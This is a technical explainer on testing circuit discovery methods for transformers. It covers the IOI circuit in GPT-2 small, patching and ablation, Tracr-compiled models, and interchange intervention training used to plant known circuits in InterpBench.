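# Testing circuit discovery methods on transformers with planted circuits

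## What is a circuit, and why plant one in a model?

Circuit discovery is the search for the small part of a neural network that carries out a particular task. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field whose researchers experiment on a trained network's internal components to try to recover the algorithm it runs. They treat the network as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph they believe is responsible for one behaviour.

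Researchers found the first circuits in language models through long series of manual experiments. From 2023 on, they wrote algorithms to do the searching, and then had to find out whether the algorithms worked. That is hard in an ordinary trained network because nobody knows the correct circuit. So some researchers build transformers (the type of network behind current language models) with a circuit they fix in advance, called a planted circuit. They run the algorithms on these transformers and compare the edges the algorithms return with those of the planted circuit.

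### The transformer as a graph

The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". The task of predicting it is called indirect object identification, or IOI. It became a standard test case after *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, performs it.

The model cuts the sentence into tokens, roughly one per word, and turns each token into a vector of numbers. Each vector then passes through 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and one MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John"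 measures how well the model does the task. Across 100,000 sentences of this form, Wang and colleagues found that this difference between the right and wrong names averaged 3.56, and that the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

Heads and MLPs never overwrite the vector. Each one reads it, computes something and adds the result. The running sum is the residual stream, a view of the transformer that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In a recent review, Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare it to a shared memory in which different components store and retrieve information. Apart from a rescaling step, this gives

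input to a node = token embedding + sum of the outputs of all earlier nodes

where the embedding is the vector the token started with. Every earlier node has its own term in the sum, so every earlier node can feed every later one directly, however many layers lie between them. Head 7.3 (layer 7, head 3, both counted from zero) contributes to the input of head 10.0 just as directly as it does to a head in layer 8. An edge is one such term: the output of one node as it enters one later node. The code that runs the model has no separate wire for it and only keeps the total.

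Researchers choose how fine to make the graph, and two circuits are comparable only if they are defined on the same graph. A head takes in a query and a key, which together determine the positions it draws from, and a value, which determines what it carries over. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) splits each head into these three inputs, which gives a graph of 32,923 edges for GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues worked with whole heads but gave each head a separate node at each token position.

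The IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues reported contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. Its main path has three steps. At the second "John", duplicate token heads detect that the name has already occurred. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) carry that signal to the end of the sentence. There, the signal makes name mover heads attend less to "John", so they copy "Mary" to the output.

### Patching and ablation

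The evidence that head 9.9, one of the name movers, does any of this comes from activation patching. The researcher runs the model on the clean input, the sentence about Mary and John, and on a corrupted input such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", storing the activations (the components' outputs) from the corrupted run. The corrupted input has the same grammar but no repeated name, so it has no single right answer. She then runs the clean input again, replaces head 9.9's output with the stored one, lets the rest of the model recompute, and reads the logits. If Mary's lead over John shrinks, the head's original output carried information the task needs.

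Patching an edge is more selective. For the edge from head 7.3 to head 9.9, she changes one term in one sum:

patched input to 9.9 = clean input − clean output of 7.3 + corrupted output of 7.3

All other nodes still receive the clean output of 7.3. Wang and colleagues used a closely related technique, path patching, to replace each head's contribution to the logits along the routes that bypass other heads. Mary's lead dropped sharply when they did this to heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. It rose for heads 10.7 and 11.10, because those two heads lower the right answer's logit.

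Ablation removes a node or an edge by replacing its value, and the result depends on the replacement value. Researchers use three kinds.

Resample ablation, also known as an interchange intervention, replaces an activation with its value on another input, as in the example above. Head 9.9 then outputs what it would for a sentence about Alice, Bob and Charlie, which is a normal activation with the wrong information in it. Conmy and colleagues preferred this method, citing an earlier argument that the alternatives push the model into states that no real input would produce.

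Mean ablation replaces a node's output with its average over a dataset. This removes information that varies across the dataset but keeps what is constant. If head 9.9 always outputs some name, the average still indicates that a name goes here, but not which one. The choice of dataset therefore matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names because the original IOI sentences always repeat a name, and averaging over those would have preserved the information that the circuit is supposed to compute.

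Zero ablation sets a node's output to zero. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later nodes may depend on a head's average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues tried zero ablation and found the results noisy.

### Faithfulness

Researchers can run a circuit by itself by ablating every node and edge outside it, then check whether the model still does the task. The circuit is faithful to the extent that its output stays close to the full model's. Wang and colleagues measured the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, where F is the average lead of the right name, M is the full model and C is the circuit. The gap was 0.46, so the 26 heads kept 87% of the original lead of 3.56. In this test they ablated only attention heads and left all the MLPs running.

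Conmy and colleagues later tested their own version of the same circuit, with edges instead of nodes, on 50 sentences from a single template. Its lead was 3.24, or 79% of the full model's 4.11. Differences like this are normal. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, surveyed the choices that go into such an experiment and found that seemingly insignificant changes to the ablation shift the scores a lot. They argue that this happens because the ablation partly defines the task. Under mean ablation, the ablated nodes still supply the information that a name comes next, while under zero ablation the circuit has to produce it.

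Even if everyone agreed on one ablation, a circuit that scored perfectly might not be the circuit the model uses. Wang and colleagues give a toy example in which a model contains two identical, disjoint groups of heads, each able to produce the correct answer, "Mary", on its own. Ablating one group leaves the output unchanged, so the other group is a perfectly faithful circuit even though it omits half of the heads involved.

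GPT-2 small has something of this kind. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, Mary's lead fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They included eight of these backup heads in the circuit. They also tested a naive circuit without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right answer. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the fuller circuit's, so faithfulness alone would favor a circuit known to be missing parts.

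They therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same set of nodes K from the circuit and the full model and checks that |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| stays small for every K. In the toy case, removing the group that the circuit includes breaks the circuit, but the full model still works through the other group, so the test reveals the omission. The real circuit passed when they chose K at random or removed one class of heads at a time. When they searched greedily for the worst K, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the full model's lead. Removing some sets of heads therefore affects the circuit and the model very differently, and the paper does not establish why.

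I think of the two questions as failing in both directions.

A circuit can pass a faithfulness test even if it omits half of the mechanism. A correct circuit can also fail the test, for instance if zero ablation removes an offset that its nodes depend on.

### Hand-found circuits as an answer key

Conmy and colleagues needed correct answers to score discovery methods, including their own, ACDC, which tests edges one at a time by patching. For three of their tasks, including IOI, they used circuits that other researchers had worked out by hand in trained language models. They then treated circuit discovery as deciding whether each edge of the model is in the circuit.

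Wang and colleagues had published a diagram of groups of heads. To turn it into a list of edges, Conmy and colleagues joined every head in one group to every head in another wherever an arrow connected the two groups. They also added all connections between these heads and the MLPs, the inputs and the outputs. This produced 1,041 edges, about 3% of the graph. Many of them are on the list because an arrow joined their groups, which is weaker evidence than a test of the edge itself. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that such lists probably include unnecessary edges and miss more important ones.

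That makes disagreements hard to interpret. On a permissive setting, ACDC returned 443 edges for IOI, some of them involving heads 9.2 and 11.11, which the hand-found circuit does not contain. Either ACDC was wrong about these heads or Wang and colleagues had overlooked them, and we can't tell which from the list of edges. Agreement is hard to interpret too. The "ground truth" consisted of circuits that people had found by manual patching, as Atkinson and Prakash (2024) explain in their course notes, *Automatic Circuit Discovery*. ACDC automates that patching, and for IOI it used the same kind of three-name corrupted sentences. It may therefore score well partly because it misses the same things as the people who found those circuits.

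In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) checked the IOI circuit by resample-ablating the nodes of GPT-2 small one by one on 10,000 IOI samples and recording how often the output then differed from the correct answer.

| Effect of ablating one node | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the IOI circuit | 0.028 | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.024 |
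| Nodes outside it | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

Nodes inside the circuit had larger effects on average, but some nodes outside it had larger effects than some inside. The measure also counts a sentence that the model gets wrong without any ablation as an effect of every node. Wang and colleagues found that the model scored the wrong name higher in 0.7% of their sentences. If Gupta and colleagues scored answers in the same way, the typical outside node's effect of 0.008 is almost entirely the model's ordinary error rate. Ablating a single node would then have had almost no effect for most nodes outside the circuit, but also for about a quarter of the nodes inside it.

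Redundancy could explain this, as Gupta and colleagues suggest, because ablating one name mover changes little if a backup head takes over. The check therefore does not refute the IOI circuit. The first MLP is a bigger problem. Ablating it gave a wrong answer in 99.9% of cases, but Gupta and colleagues left it out of the comparison because Wang and colleagues had not studied it. Gupta and colleagues also say that the answer key used for ACDC does not count it as part of the circuit. Yet Conmy and colleagues describe the key as including all connections between the MLPs and the circuit's heads, which would seem to cover the first MLP. This leaves it unclear whether the key includes a node that the task almost always needs.

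Despite this, IOI is still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses GPT-2 small on this task as its test case, partly because so much earlier work is available for comparison. But to score a discovery method edge by edge, researchers need a model whose circuit they know without having to search for it. They can compile a program into a transformer's weights, as the compiler Tracr does. Or they can train a transformer with a loss that makes chosen nodes perform chosen functions and keeps the other nodes from affecting the output, which is how Gupta and colleagues made the models in InterpBench.

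## How does a compiler build a transformer with a known circuit?

Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, converts a short program into the weights of a transformer that runs it, without any training. Tracr assigns each operation in the program to a particular head or MLP, so whoever wrote the program knows which nodes are in the circuit and what passes between them.

### RASP

Tracr's input language is RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) designed in *Thinking Like Transformers* as a model of what a transformer can compute. A RASP program works on sequences of the same length as the input. It starts with two: `tokens`, which is the input itself, and `indices`, which numbers the positions from zero. The programmer makes new sequences with two kinds of operation.

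The compiler turns elementwise operations into MLPs. An elementwise operation computes each entry of its output from the entries at the same position in its inputs. For example, on the input "hello", `indices + 1` gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

A program moves information between positions using select and aggregate, which together become an attention head. Select compares the key at every position with the query at every position and marks each pair true or false. Aggregate takes a third sequence, the values, and for each query position averages the values at the positions marked true. If each position selects itself and everything before it, and the values are 10, 20, 30, the result is 10, 15, 20.

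RASP has no other way to combine positions, and it has no loops whose length depends on the input. A transformer could not run such a loop either, because it has a fixed number of layers.

Weiss and colleagues used a program to work out how many layers and heads a task needs, then trained a transformer of that size instead of writing its weights. One task was to count, for each token, how many distinct tokens occur equally often in the input. They trained a two-layer transformer on both the correct answers and the attention patterns that the program implies. It reached 99.9% accuracy, and its attention patterns resembled the program's. But similar attention patterns do not show what the MLPs compute, so such a model provides weak ground truth for testing circuit discovery.

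### Compiling a program that counts "x" tokens

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, replaced the training with a direct calculation of the weights. Their main example is frac_prevs, which gives the share of "x" tokens up to each position:

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input a, x, b, x, the first line gives 0, 1, 0, 1. The second line makes each position select itself and all earlier positions. The third line averages the zeros and ones over the selected positions, which gives 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

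Tracr first traces the program into a graph. Each operation becomes a node, and a link runs from one operation to another that uses its result. Here `tokens` links to `is_x`, and `is_x` and `indices` both link to `frac_prevs`.

Next, Tracr lists the values that each node can take, which determine how it can store each variable in the residual stream. The list is finite because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum input length in advance. By default, Tracr uses a categorical, or one-hot, encoding, which gives a variable one direction for every possible value, with a 1 in the direction of its current value and 0 in the others. A numerical variable gets a single direction, and its value is the size of the vector along that direction. The variables `is_x` and `frac_prevs` are numerical because the program takes an average, and the average of several one-hot vectors is generally not one-hot.

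Tracr then translates each operation separately. For categorical variables, the MLP acts as a lookup table from input to output values. For numerical variables, it approximates the function in pieces placed around the values that can occur.

The attention head needs one matrix that compares queries with keys to score each pair of positions, and another that copies the value into the output's directions. Pairs that the program selects get a score of 100, and the others get 0. A softmax then makes each position's weight proportional to the exponential of its score.

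If a position selects nothing, the head would attend to every position equally, because softmax weights always add up to 1. To prevent this, Lindner and colleagues require every input to begin with a special start token, and give that token a score of 50 in heads of this kind. At the position of "b" in the example, the tokens a, x and b score 100, the start token 50 and the last x 0. The three tokens that score 100 each get a weight of almost exactly 1/3, because a lead of 50 over the start token makes their weights e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, times larger. If no token had scored 100, nearly all the weight would have gone to the start token.

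Tracr then arranges these components into layers, each consisting of attention followed by an MLP. The MLP that computes `is_x` needs only the tokens, so it goes in the first layer. The attention head needs `is_x`, so it goes in the second. The first layer's attention and the second layer's MLP are unused. Tracr gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, orthogonal to all the others, and reserves them through the whole network. Finally, it converts everything to ordinary weight matrices.

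The model that Lindner and colleagues compiled has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. The input takes up 12 of them, including one that marks the start token and one that always holds the value 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. On the example input, the components add the following:

| Component | Variable it writes | a | x | b | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | token and position | a, 0 | x, 1 | b, 2 | x, 3 |
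| Attention, layer 1 | none | | | | |
| MLP, layer 1 | `is_x` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention, layer 2 | `frac_prevs` | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| MLP, layer 2 | none | | | | |

The model's output is whatever the `frac_prevs` direction contains at the end.

Tracr does not accept every RASP program. Weiss and colleagues let programmers join two selections with "and" or "or", but Lindner and colleagues removed this option except in simple cases. With "or", adding the scores of two selections gives 1 where only one condition holds and 2 where both do. Once Tracr scales these scores up, the softmax puts almost all the weight on the positions where both hold, although "or" should also select those where only one does.

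A programmer can work around this by combining the variables into pairs and selecting on the pairs. Lindner and colleagues chose not to automate that, partly because it takes up extra dimensions. Automating it would also have added MLPs that match no line of the program, and broken the rule that each selection in the program becomes one head in the model. Anyone who uses the program as an answer key relies on that rule.

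### List reversal and the size of the two circuits

The second program that later tests rely on reverses a list. It appears in the documentation that DeepMind publishes with Tracr:

```
opp_index = length - indices - 1
flip      = select(indices, opp_index, ==)
reverse   = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For the list 1, 2, 3, `opp_index` is 2, 1, 0, so the first position selects the last and copies its token. The output is 3, 2, 1. Each position selects exactly one position, so no averaging is needed and the tokens can keep their one-hot encoding.

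Computing the length takes extra steps because Tracr has no built-in variable for it. A head attends equally to all the tokens and the start token, and outputs the fraction of its attention that goes to the start token. With three tokens, this fraction is 1/4. An MLP then recovers the length as 1/(1/4) − 1 = 3. A second MLP must subtract the index before the second head can do the copying. Since attention and MLPs alternate, the second MLP is in layer 2 and the copying head is in layer 3. This matches the three-layer transformer that Conmy and colleagues used for this task.

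Both models were test cases for ACDC and the methods compared with it. In the graphs used for these tests, the circuit for frac_prevs has 10 edges and the one for reversal has 15. The three lines of frac_prevs imply only five connections: tokens to the MLP, positions to the head's query, positions to its key, the MLP to its value, and the head to the output. The graph presumably has more edges because it treats queries, keys and values as separate nodes.

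Patching also had to be adjusted for frac_prevs, where the head's query and key depend only on position and so are the same in every input. Replacing these activations with their values from another input changes nothing, which makes the connections seem unimportant. Conmy and colleagues had to randomize the position embeddings in the corrupted runs to make these parts of the circuit detectable.

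### How compiled models differ from trained ones

Gupta and colleagues plotted the weights of one MLP matrix in three transformers that all perform frac_prevs: one compiled by Tracr, one trained in the ordinary way, and one from InterpBench, which they trained to contain the circuit. The compiled model's weights were distributed very differently from those of the other two. They point out that in Tracr models generally, most weights and activations are zero and the task uses only a small part of the activations.

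The empty components probably matter most for circuit discovery. Half of the attention and MLP slots in the compiled frac_prevs model add exactly zero to the residual stream on every input. Any kind of ablation of an empty component replaces zero with zero, so every edge that leaves it has an effect of exactly zero. In a trained model, few effects are exactly zero, so a method needs a rule for which ones are small enough to ignore.

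A compiled model is also easier to interpret because it stores its variables in separate directions. Trained networks seem to store more variables than they have dimensions, so variables share directions, which is called superposition. The compiled model's variables even line up with individual coordinates of the residual stream, so a person can read them off by printing the activations. Lindner and colleagues mention that rotating the coordinates would hide this alignment, but the variables would still not overlap.

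The compiled weights are readable enough that a neural network can often translate them back into RASP. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated and compiled about 533,000 random programs, trained a network to do this translation, and tested it on 1,000 new programs. It reproduced 26% of the programs exactly, and in 73% of cases it produced a program that gave the same outputs as the original. The programs had only 5 to 12 lines, and the network was about a thousand times larger than the models it translated. Thurnherr and Riesen do not expect the result to transfer directly to trained models, whose weights are dense and much less structured.

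Compiled models also leave out some kinds of computation. RASP programs produce definite answers instead of the probabilities a language model produces. Lindner and colleagues say that RASP therefore cannot express heads that only make a word more or less likely, like those in the IOI circuit. Tracr also omits layer normalization, the rescaling step that ordinary transformers apply before each component reads the residual stream.

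Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled models a minimum bar, since a method might pass by exploiting the models' tidy structure. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, argue that a method which can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones, so failing on a compiled model would count against it. Lindner and colleagues are more cautious about failures, because a method could conceivably depend on some feature that only trained models have. Caution was right in the case of the position embeddings, where ordinary patching misses part of the frac_prevs circuit because of how the corrupted inputs are made, not because of the search algorithm. A failure on a compiled model is still worth taking seriously, but its cause has to be found.

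### Compressing the residual stream

Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They froze all the compiled weights and trained a single D × d matrix W, where D is the original number of dimensions and d the smaller one. Each component's output y enters the compressed stream as yW, and a component that reads the stream z receives zWᵀ. They trained W to give the right final output and to keep each layer's output close to that of the original model.

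The `frac_prevs` model could be compressed from 14 dimensions to 6 without hurting performance. In the 8-dimensional version, the learned compression matrix W mostly kept separate directions for the input token "x" and the variables `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. It dropped the directions for the tokens "a", "b" and "c", since the task depends only on whether a token is "x". The position variables shared directions, a simple case of superposition.

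Compression was less faithful for a second program, which sorts a list of distinct numbers. The compressed model was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable that holds each number's target position. The compiler had stored this variable as a one-hot vector, but the compressed model seemed to store it as a single number. The compressed model therefore sorted the list somewhat differently, and the compiler's labels no longer described it exactly.

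Compression also leaves the empty components empty, because if a head outputs y = 0, then yW = 0 for any W. Gupta and colleagues make this objection, noting that compression changes how the model stores its variables but not the model's structure. This makes compression poorly suited to testing circuit discovery, since the known circuit becomes less certain and a method can still rule out much of the model just because those parts do nothing. Training a new transformer to follow the compiled program, as Gupta and colleagues did, can give the other components nonzero weights.

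### More programs and newer compilers

Two programs are too few to compare methods with any confidence, and RASP is awkward to write. Thurnherr and Scheurer tried to generate more programs with language models. They chose 121 simple algorithms and gave GPT-4 a description of each, along with an explanation of RASP. To count as correct, a program had to run without errors and match a Python version of the algorithm on 1,000 inputs. It also had to pass Tracr's validator and compile, and the compiled transformer had to match on the same 1,000 inputs.

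GPT-4 wrote 49 of the 121 programs correctly, and Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the rest by hand. In a separate test with 20 finished programs as examples and up to five attempts per task, GPT-4 Turbo solved 57 of the other 101. It solved 96% of them when it could write in Python, so the algorithms were not too hard for it. Thurnherr and Scheurer suspect that the models had seen little RASP in training. These were models from 2024, so their success rates are weak evidence of what current models could do.

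The resulting collection, TracrBench, consists mostly of programs with 3 to 10 RASP operations. The longest has 43, and the largest compiled transformers have 2.7 million parameters. Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend TracrBench for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them, because it is small and compiled weights differ so much from trained ones. Gupta and colleagues later used 59 of its programs as the starting point for trained models in InterpBench.

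The size of lookup tables is one obstacle to compiling larger programs. If an operation depends on five variables with ten possible values each, a full table needs 100,000 entries. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents a language and compiler that store only the rules a program needs, which in some cases makes the MLPs smaller by many orders of magnitude. ALTA also allows loops by using the same weights in every layer. Shaw and colleagues used it mainly to study which algorithms transformers can represent and learn. Like Tracr, it produces models without layer normalization, so it helps more with program size than with making the weights realistic.

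Researchers still use Tracr when they need to be certain of a model's mechanism. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compiles two programs that give identical outputs on every sequence of a's and b's up to length four but compute them in different ways. Researchers can't tell the two models apart from these outputs, but they can from the compiler's record of what each component represents. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also starts from Tracr models, but converts them into transformers with more realistic weights before studying them.

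Other recent work puts compiled programs inside existing language models. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains a language model to reproduce the internal representations of a Tracr model. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) describes how to write exact circuits into a pretrained model's weights without training. Tracr's constructions assume MLPs with bias terms, a fixed embedding for each position and no normalization. Many current models break all three assumptions, so those constructions would not work in them. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists compilers that have put a processor and a file system into small Qwen models, and adds one that embeds the calculations of another trained network.

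These compilers could in principle give circuit discovery a harder test, with a known circuit surrounded by ordinary trained components. The ground truth would be less complete than Tracr's, though, because the host model might have learned its own way of doing the same task, and only the edges the compiler added would be known.

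## How is a known circuit trained into a transformer?

Gupta and colleagues extended interchange intervention training (IIT) to train circuits into the InterpBench models. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced IIT in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* to build known causal structure into networks for vision, navigation and language tasks.

### Interchange intervention training

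Geiger and colleagues control what a node will do by applying interchange interventions, or resample ablations, during training. Researchers usually apply these interventions to an already trained network to find out what a node does.

IIT needs a program, a network and an alignment, which assigns each variable of the program to one or more nodes of the network. For the program `frac_prevs`, which computes the share of "x" tokens so far, the alignment might assign the variable `is_x` to the MLP in the first layer. Each training step takes two inputs, called the base and the source. For example, the base could be a, x, b, x and the source could be x, x, a, a.

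1. Run the program on the source and store `is_x`, which is 1, 1, 0, 0.
2. Run the program on the base, but with the stored `is_x`. The output is 1, 1, 2/3, 1/2.
3. Do the same in the network, replacing the MLP's output on the base with its output on the source.
4. Adjust the network's weights so that its output moves closer to 1, 1, 2/3, 1/2.

The loss adds up the mismatches over pairs of inputs:

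IIT loss = Σ Loss(program on b with V from s, network on b with Π(V) from s)

where b is the base, s the source, V a variable of the program and Π(V) the nodes aligned with it. Loss is an ordinary measure of error, such as cross-entropy or squared error. The gradient flows back through both runs of the network. Through the source run, it trains the aligned node to supply the right information, and through the base run it trains the later nodes to use it.

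Correct answers alone do not guarantee this structure, as Geiger and colleagues illustrate with a tiny network that computes "p and q". It has two hidden nodes, and p and q are each 0 or 1:

h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q

h₂ = 0.05p + 0.50q

output "true" if h₁ + h₂ > 1

The sum is 1.05 when p and q are both 1 and at most 0.55 otherwise, so the network is always right. Suppose we align h₁ with p and h₂ with q, then patch h₁ from the source p = 1, q = 0 into the base p = 0, q = 1. In the program, p becomes 1 while q stays 1, so the answer is "true". In the network, h₁ becomes 0.45 while h₂ stays 0.50, so the sum is 0.95 and the output is "false". The network outputs "true" only when p also makes its small contribution to h₂, which the program does not have.

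There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two nodes to patch, giving 32 possible interventions. The network and the program agree on 26 of them. This share, 81.25%, is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). After one training update on the pair above, the network and the program agree on all 32.

Geiger and colleagues prove that when the IIT loss is zero, the program is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that interventions on the program correctly predict the effects of the matching interventions on the network. The loss does not have to reach zero for this to hold. In the example, the IIA was 100% after the update even though the loss was still above zero.

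### Nodes that IIT never patches

This guarantee covers only the nodes included in the alignment. Gupta and colleagues point out that IIT never patches the other nodes, so it doesn't prevent them from affecting the output. Their example pairs a program that computes 3x + 2 with a three-node network in which only one node belongs to the circuit. The other two nodes can still affect the output even when the network is perfectly accurate and the aligned node responds correctly to every intervention.

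Suppose, for instance, that the network's output is the sum of these nodes:

| Node | Aligned with the program? | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | x |
| B | no | 2A + 2 |
| C | no | 0 |

For x = 1, the output is 1 + 4 = 5, which is correct. If we patch A with its value for x = 5, B recomputes and gives 12, so the output is 17, which matches the program's 3 · 5 + 2. The same holds for any pair of inputs, so the IIT loss is zero. But if we patch B alone, the output is 1 + 12 = 13 instead of 5, even though B is supposedly outside the circuit. B does most of the arithmetic, yet anyone who used this circuit as an answer key would mark a discovery method wrong for finding it.

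In a later account of the project, Gupta argues that Geiger and colleagues proved less than they claimed. The definition of abstraction they cite also requires the network to behave correctly after interventions on nodes outside the circuit, and their loss doesn't measure this. He had Claude, a language model, write out the formal argument, but the example above shows the same gap.

The problem also occurs in practice. Gupta and colleagues trained networks with plain IIT until the IIA reached 100%, then patched every node. In the seven randomly chosen tasks they plotted, the IIT networks consistently had nodes outside the circuit that strongly affected the output.

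### Strict interchange intervention training

To close the gap, they added a second loss that patches the nodes outside the circuit and penalizes any change in the answer. They call the result strict interchange intervention training, or SIIT. The new strictness loss is

strictness loss = Σ Loss(correct answer for b, network on b with U from s)

where U is a node that the alignment leaves out. In the 3x + 2 network, patching B gave 13 when the correct answer was 5, so the strictness loss would push B towards an output that does not depend on x. A third loss, the behavior loss, is ordinary training on the correct answers without any patching.

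| Loss | Node patched | Output the network should give |
|---|---|---|
| IIT | one in the circuit | the program's output after the same intervention |
| Strictness | one outside the circuit | the correct answer for the base |
| Behavior | none | the correct answer for the base |

The training loop draws a base and a source, picks a variable of the program at random, computes the IIT loss and updates the transformer's weights. It then picks a random node outside the circuit and updates the weights again with the strictness loss. A third update uses the behavior loss. Gupta and colleagues gave the IIT and behavior losses a weight of 1. They gave the strictness loss a weight of 0.4 for most of the 16 main models, but frac_prevs needed 10.

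These models were trained until both IIA and a new measure, strict interchange intervention accuracy (SIIA), reached 100% on held-out inputs. SIIA is the share of interventions on nodes outside the circuit that leave the output unchanged. Training each model took about 1 to 8 hours on one graphics card.

Training is sensitive to its settings. In a test on four tasks with at most 10 passes through the data, the best strictness weight was 0.5 on average. Lower values reduced SIIA and higher values reduced IIA, as expected if the two losses compete. In a longer test on seven tasks, the standard deviation of each accuracy averaged between 7 and 9 percentage points, and some tasks were much more stable than others.

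In the finished models, circuit nodes generally affect the answer more than other nodes do. In 11 of the 16 models, patching any circuit node with its value from another input almost always changed the answer. The median effect of nodes outside the circuit was zero in every model, and the largest effect of any such node was 9%, in frac_prevs. In the model that copies its input, however, the effects of circuit nodes range from 0 to 100%, so at least one of them has no measurable effect. A method that leaves out such a node still gets a lower score.

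The strictness loss allows a node outside the circuit to output any constant, not just zero, because replacing a constant with itself changes nothing. Zero ablation can still disturb the model by removing that constant. When a method patches with values from other inputs, however, such a node behaves much like the empty components of a compiled model. Its effects are unlikely to be exactly zero, but there is little activity outside the circuit to distort the results.

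Gupta says the team also tried blocking gradients outside the circuit and freezing the weights there, but neither worked as well. He suspects that the randomly initialized nodes kept adding noise to a very small residual stream, whereas the strictness loss made some of their outputs much smaller.

All three losses treat a head as a single node, so training does not determine whether the head gets its information through its query, key or value. Gupta and colleagues merge these three inputs when they score discovery methods.

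### Patching several outside nodes at once

The original strictness loss patches one outside node at a time, so the trained model can still have the kind of backup behavior that GPT-2 small shows in the IOI task. Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, describe a hypothetical case in which two heads outside the circuit perform the same step as a head inside it. A later MLP could compare the three outputs and discard any one that differs from the other two. Patching either outside head alone would then change nothing, so the strictness loss would be low even though both heads take part in the task.

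The solution is to patch each node outside the circuit with probability one half, independently of the others. With two heads outside the circuit, a quarter of the training steps patch both, half patch one, and a quarter patch neither, so the network no longer always has at least one of the two intact.

This makes backup behavior harder to learn but does not rule it out, especially in larger networks. The frac_prevs circuit has two nodes, which leaves eight outside it in a two-layer network with four heads per layer. On average, only one step in 256 patches all eight. Anders and Garriga-Alonso speculate that SIIT might allow backup behavior but do not report observing it.

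They changed the updates as well. Gupta and colleagues had used three separate updates because adding up the losses gave worse results. Anders and Garriga-Alonso found the same with the default settings of Adam, the standard optimizer, but disliked the idea of a network moving back and forth between three different goals. Adam scales its steps by a running average of past squared gradients, which by default goes back about a thousand steps. When they shortened this to about ten steps, training on the sum of the losses worked:

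total loss = IIT loss + strictness loss + behavior loss

with each term multiplied by its weight. They also made the measurement of IIA more thorough. The earlier code had checked only one node per batch of validation inputs, so they changed it to check every aligned node and take the average.

Gupta and colleagues adopted the summed loss and random patching for the 69 models they later added to InterpBench. They used the original training loop for the 16 models in their published comparison of discovery methods, so those models lack the safeguard against backup behavior. Accuracy falls in 14 of the 16 when mean ablation replaces all the nodes outside the circuit at once. Backup behavior would cause such a drop, but there are other possible causes.

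### The models in InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a collection of 86 models, 85 based on RASP programs and one on IOI. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench. Tracr compiles each program into a transformer, which serves as the high-level model for SIIT. Each circuit component stays in the same layer, but the trained transformer has up to four heads per layer, while the compiled one usually has one or two. Gupta and colleagues randomly choose which of the trained transformer's heads will belong to the circuit.

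The 16 main tasks include frac_prevs, removing consecutive duplicates, and labeling each token as rare, common or frequent. Many of the later tasks apply one function to every number in a list, such as cubing it or checking whether it is prime. Not all of the later models reached 100% on both measures. The model that counts how often each token occurs had an IIA of 99.92% and an SIIA of 99.62%.

The circuits are very small. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, labeled every node in 84 of them to test whether AI agents can work out what each node does. They counted 120 MLPs and 43 heads, an average of 1.94 nodes per circuit, and the circuits ranged from 1 to 10 nodes. At least 41 of the circuits therefore have no attention head and process each position separately. Finding such a circuit mostly means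 finding the right MLP, so it is a weak test of whether a method can trace information from one position to another.

Gupta and colleagues count 85 models from programs and one for IOI, while Khan and colleagues count 84 and two. The Hugging Face repository contains two IOI folders. The list of 16 main tasks and the list of 69 later ones both include removing consecutive duplicates, so Gupta and colleagues may have counted that task twice.

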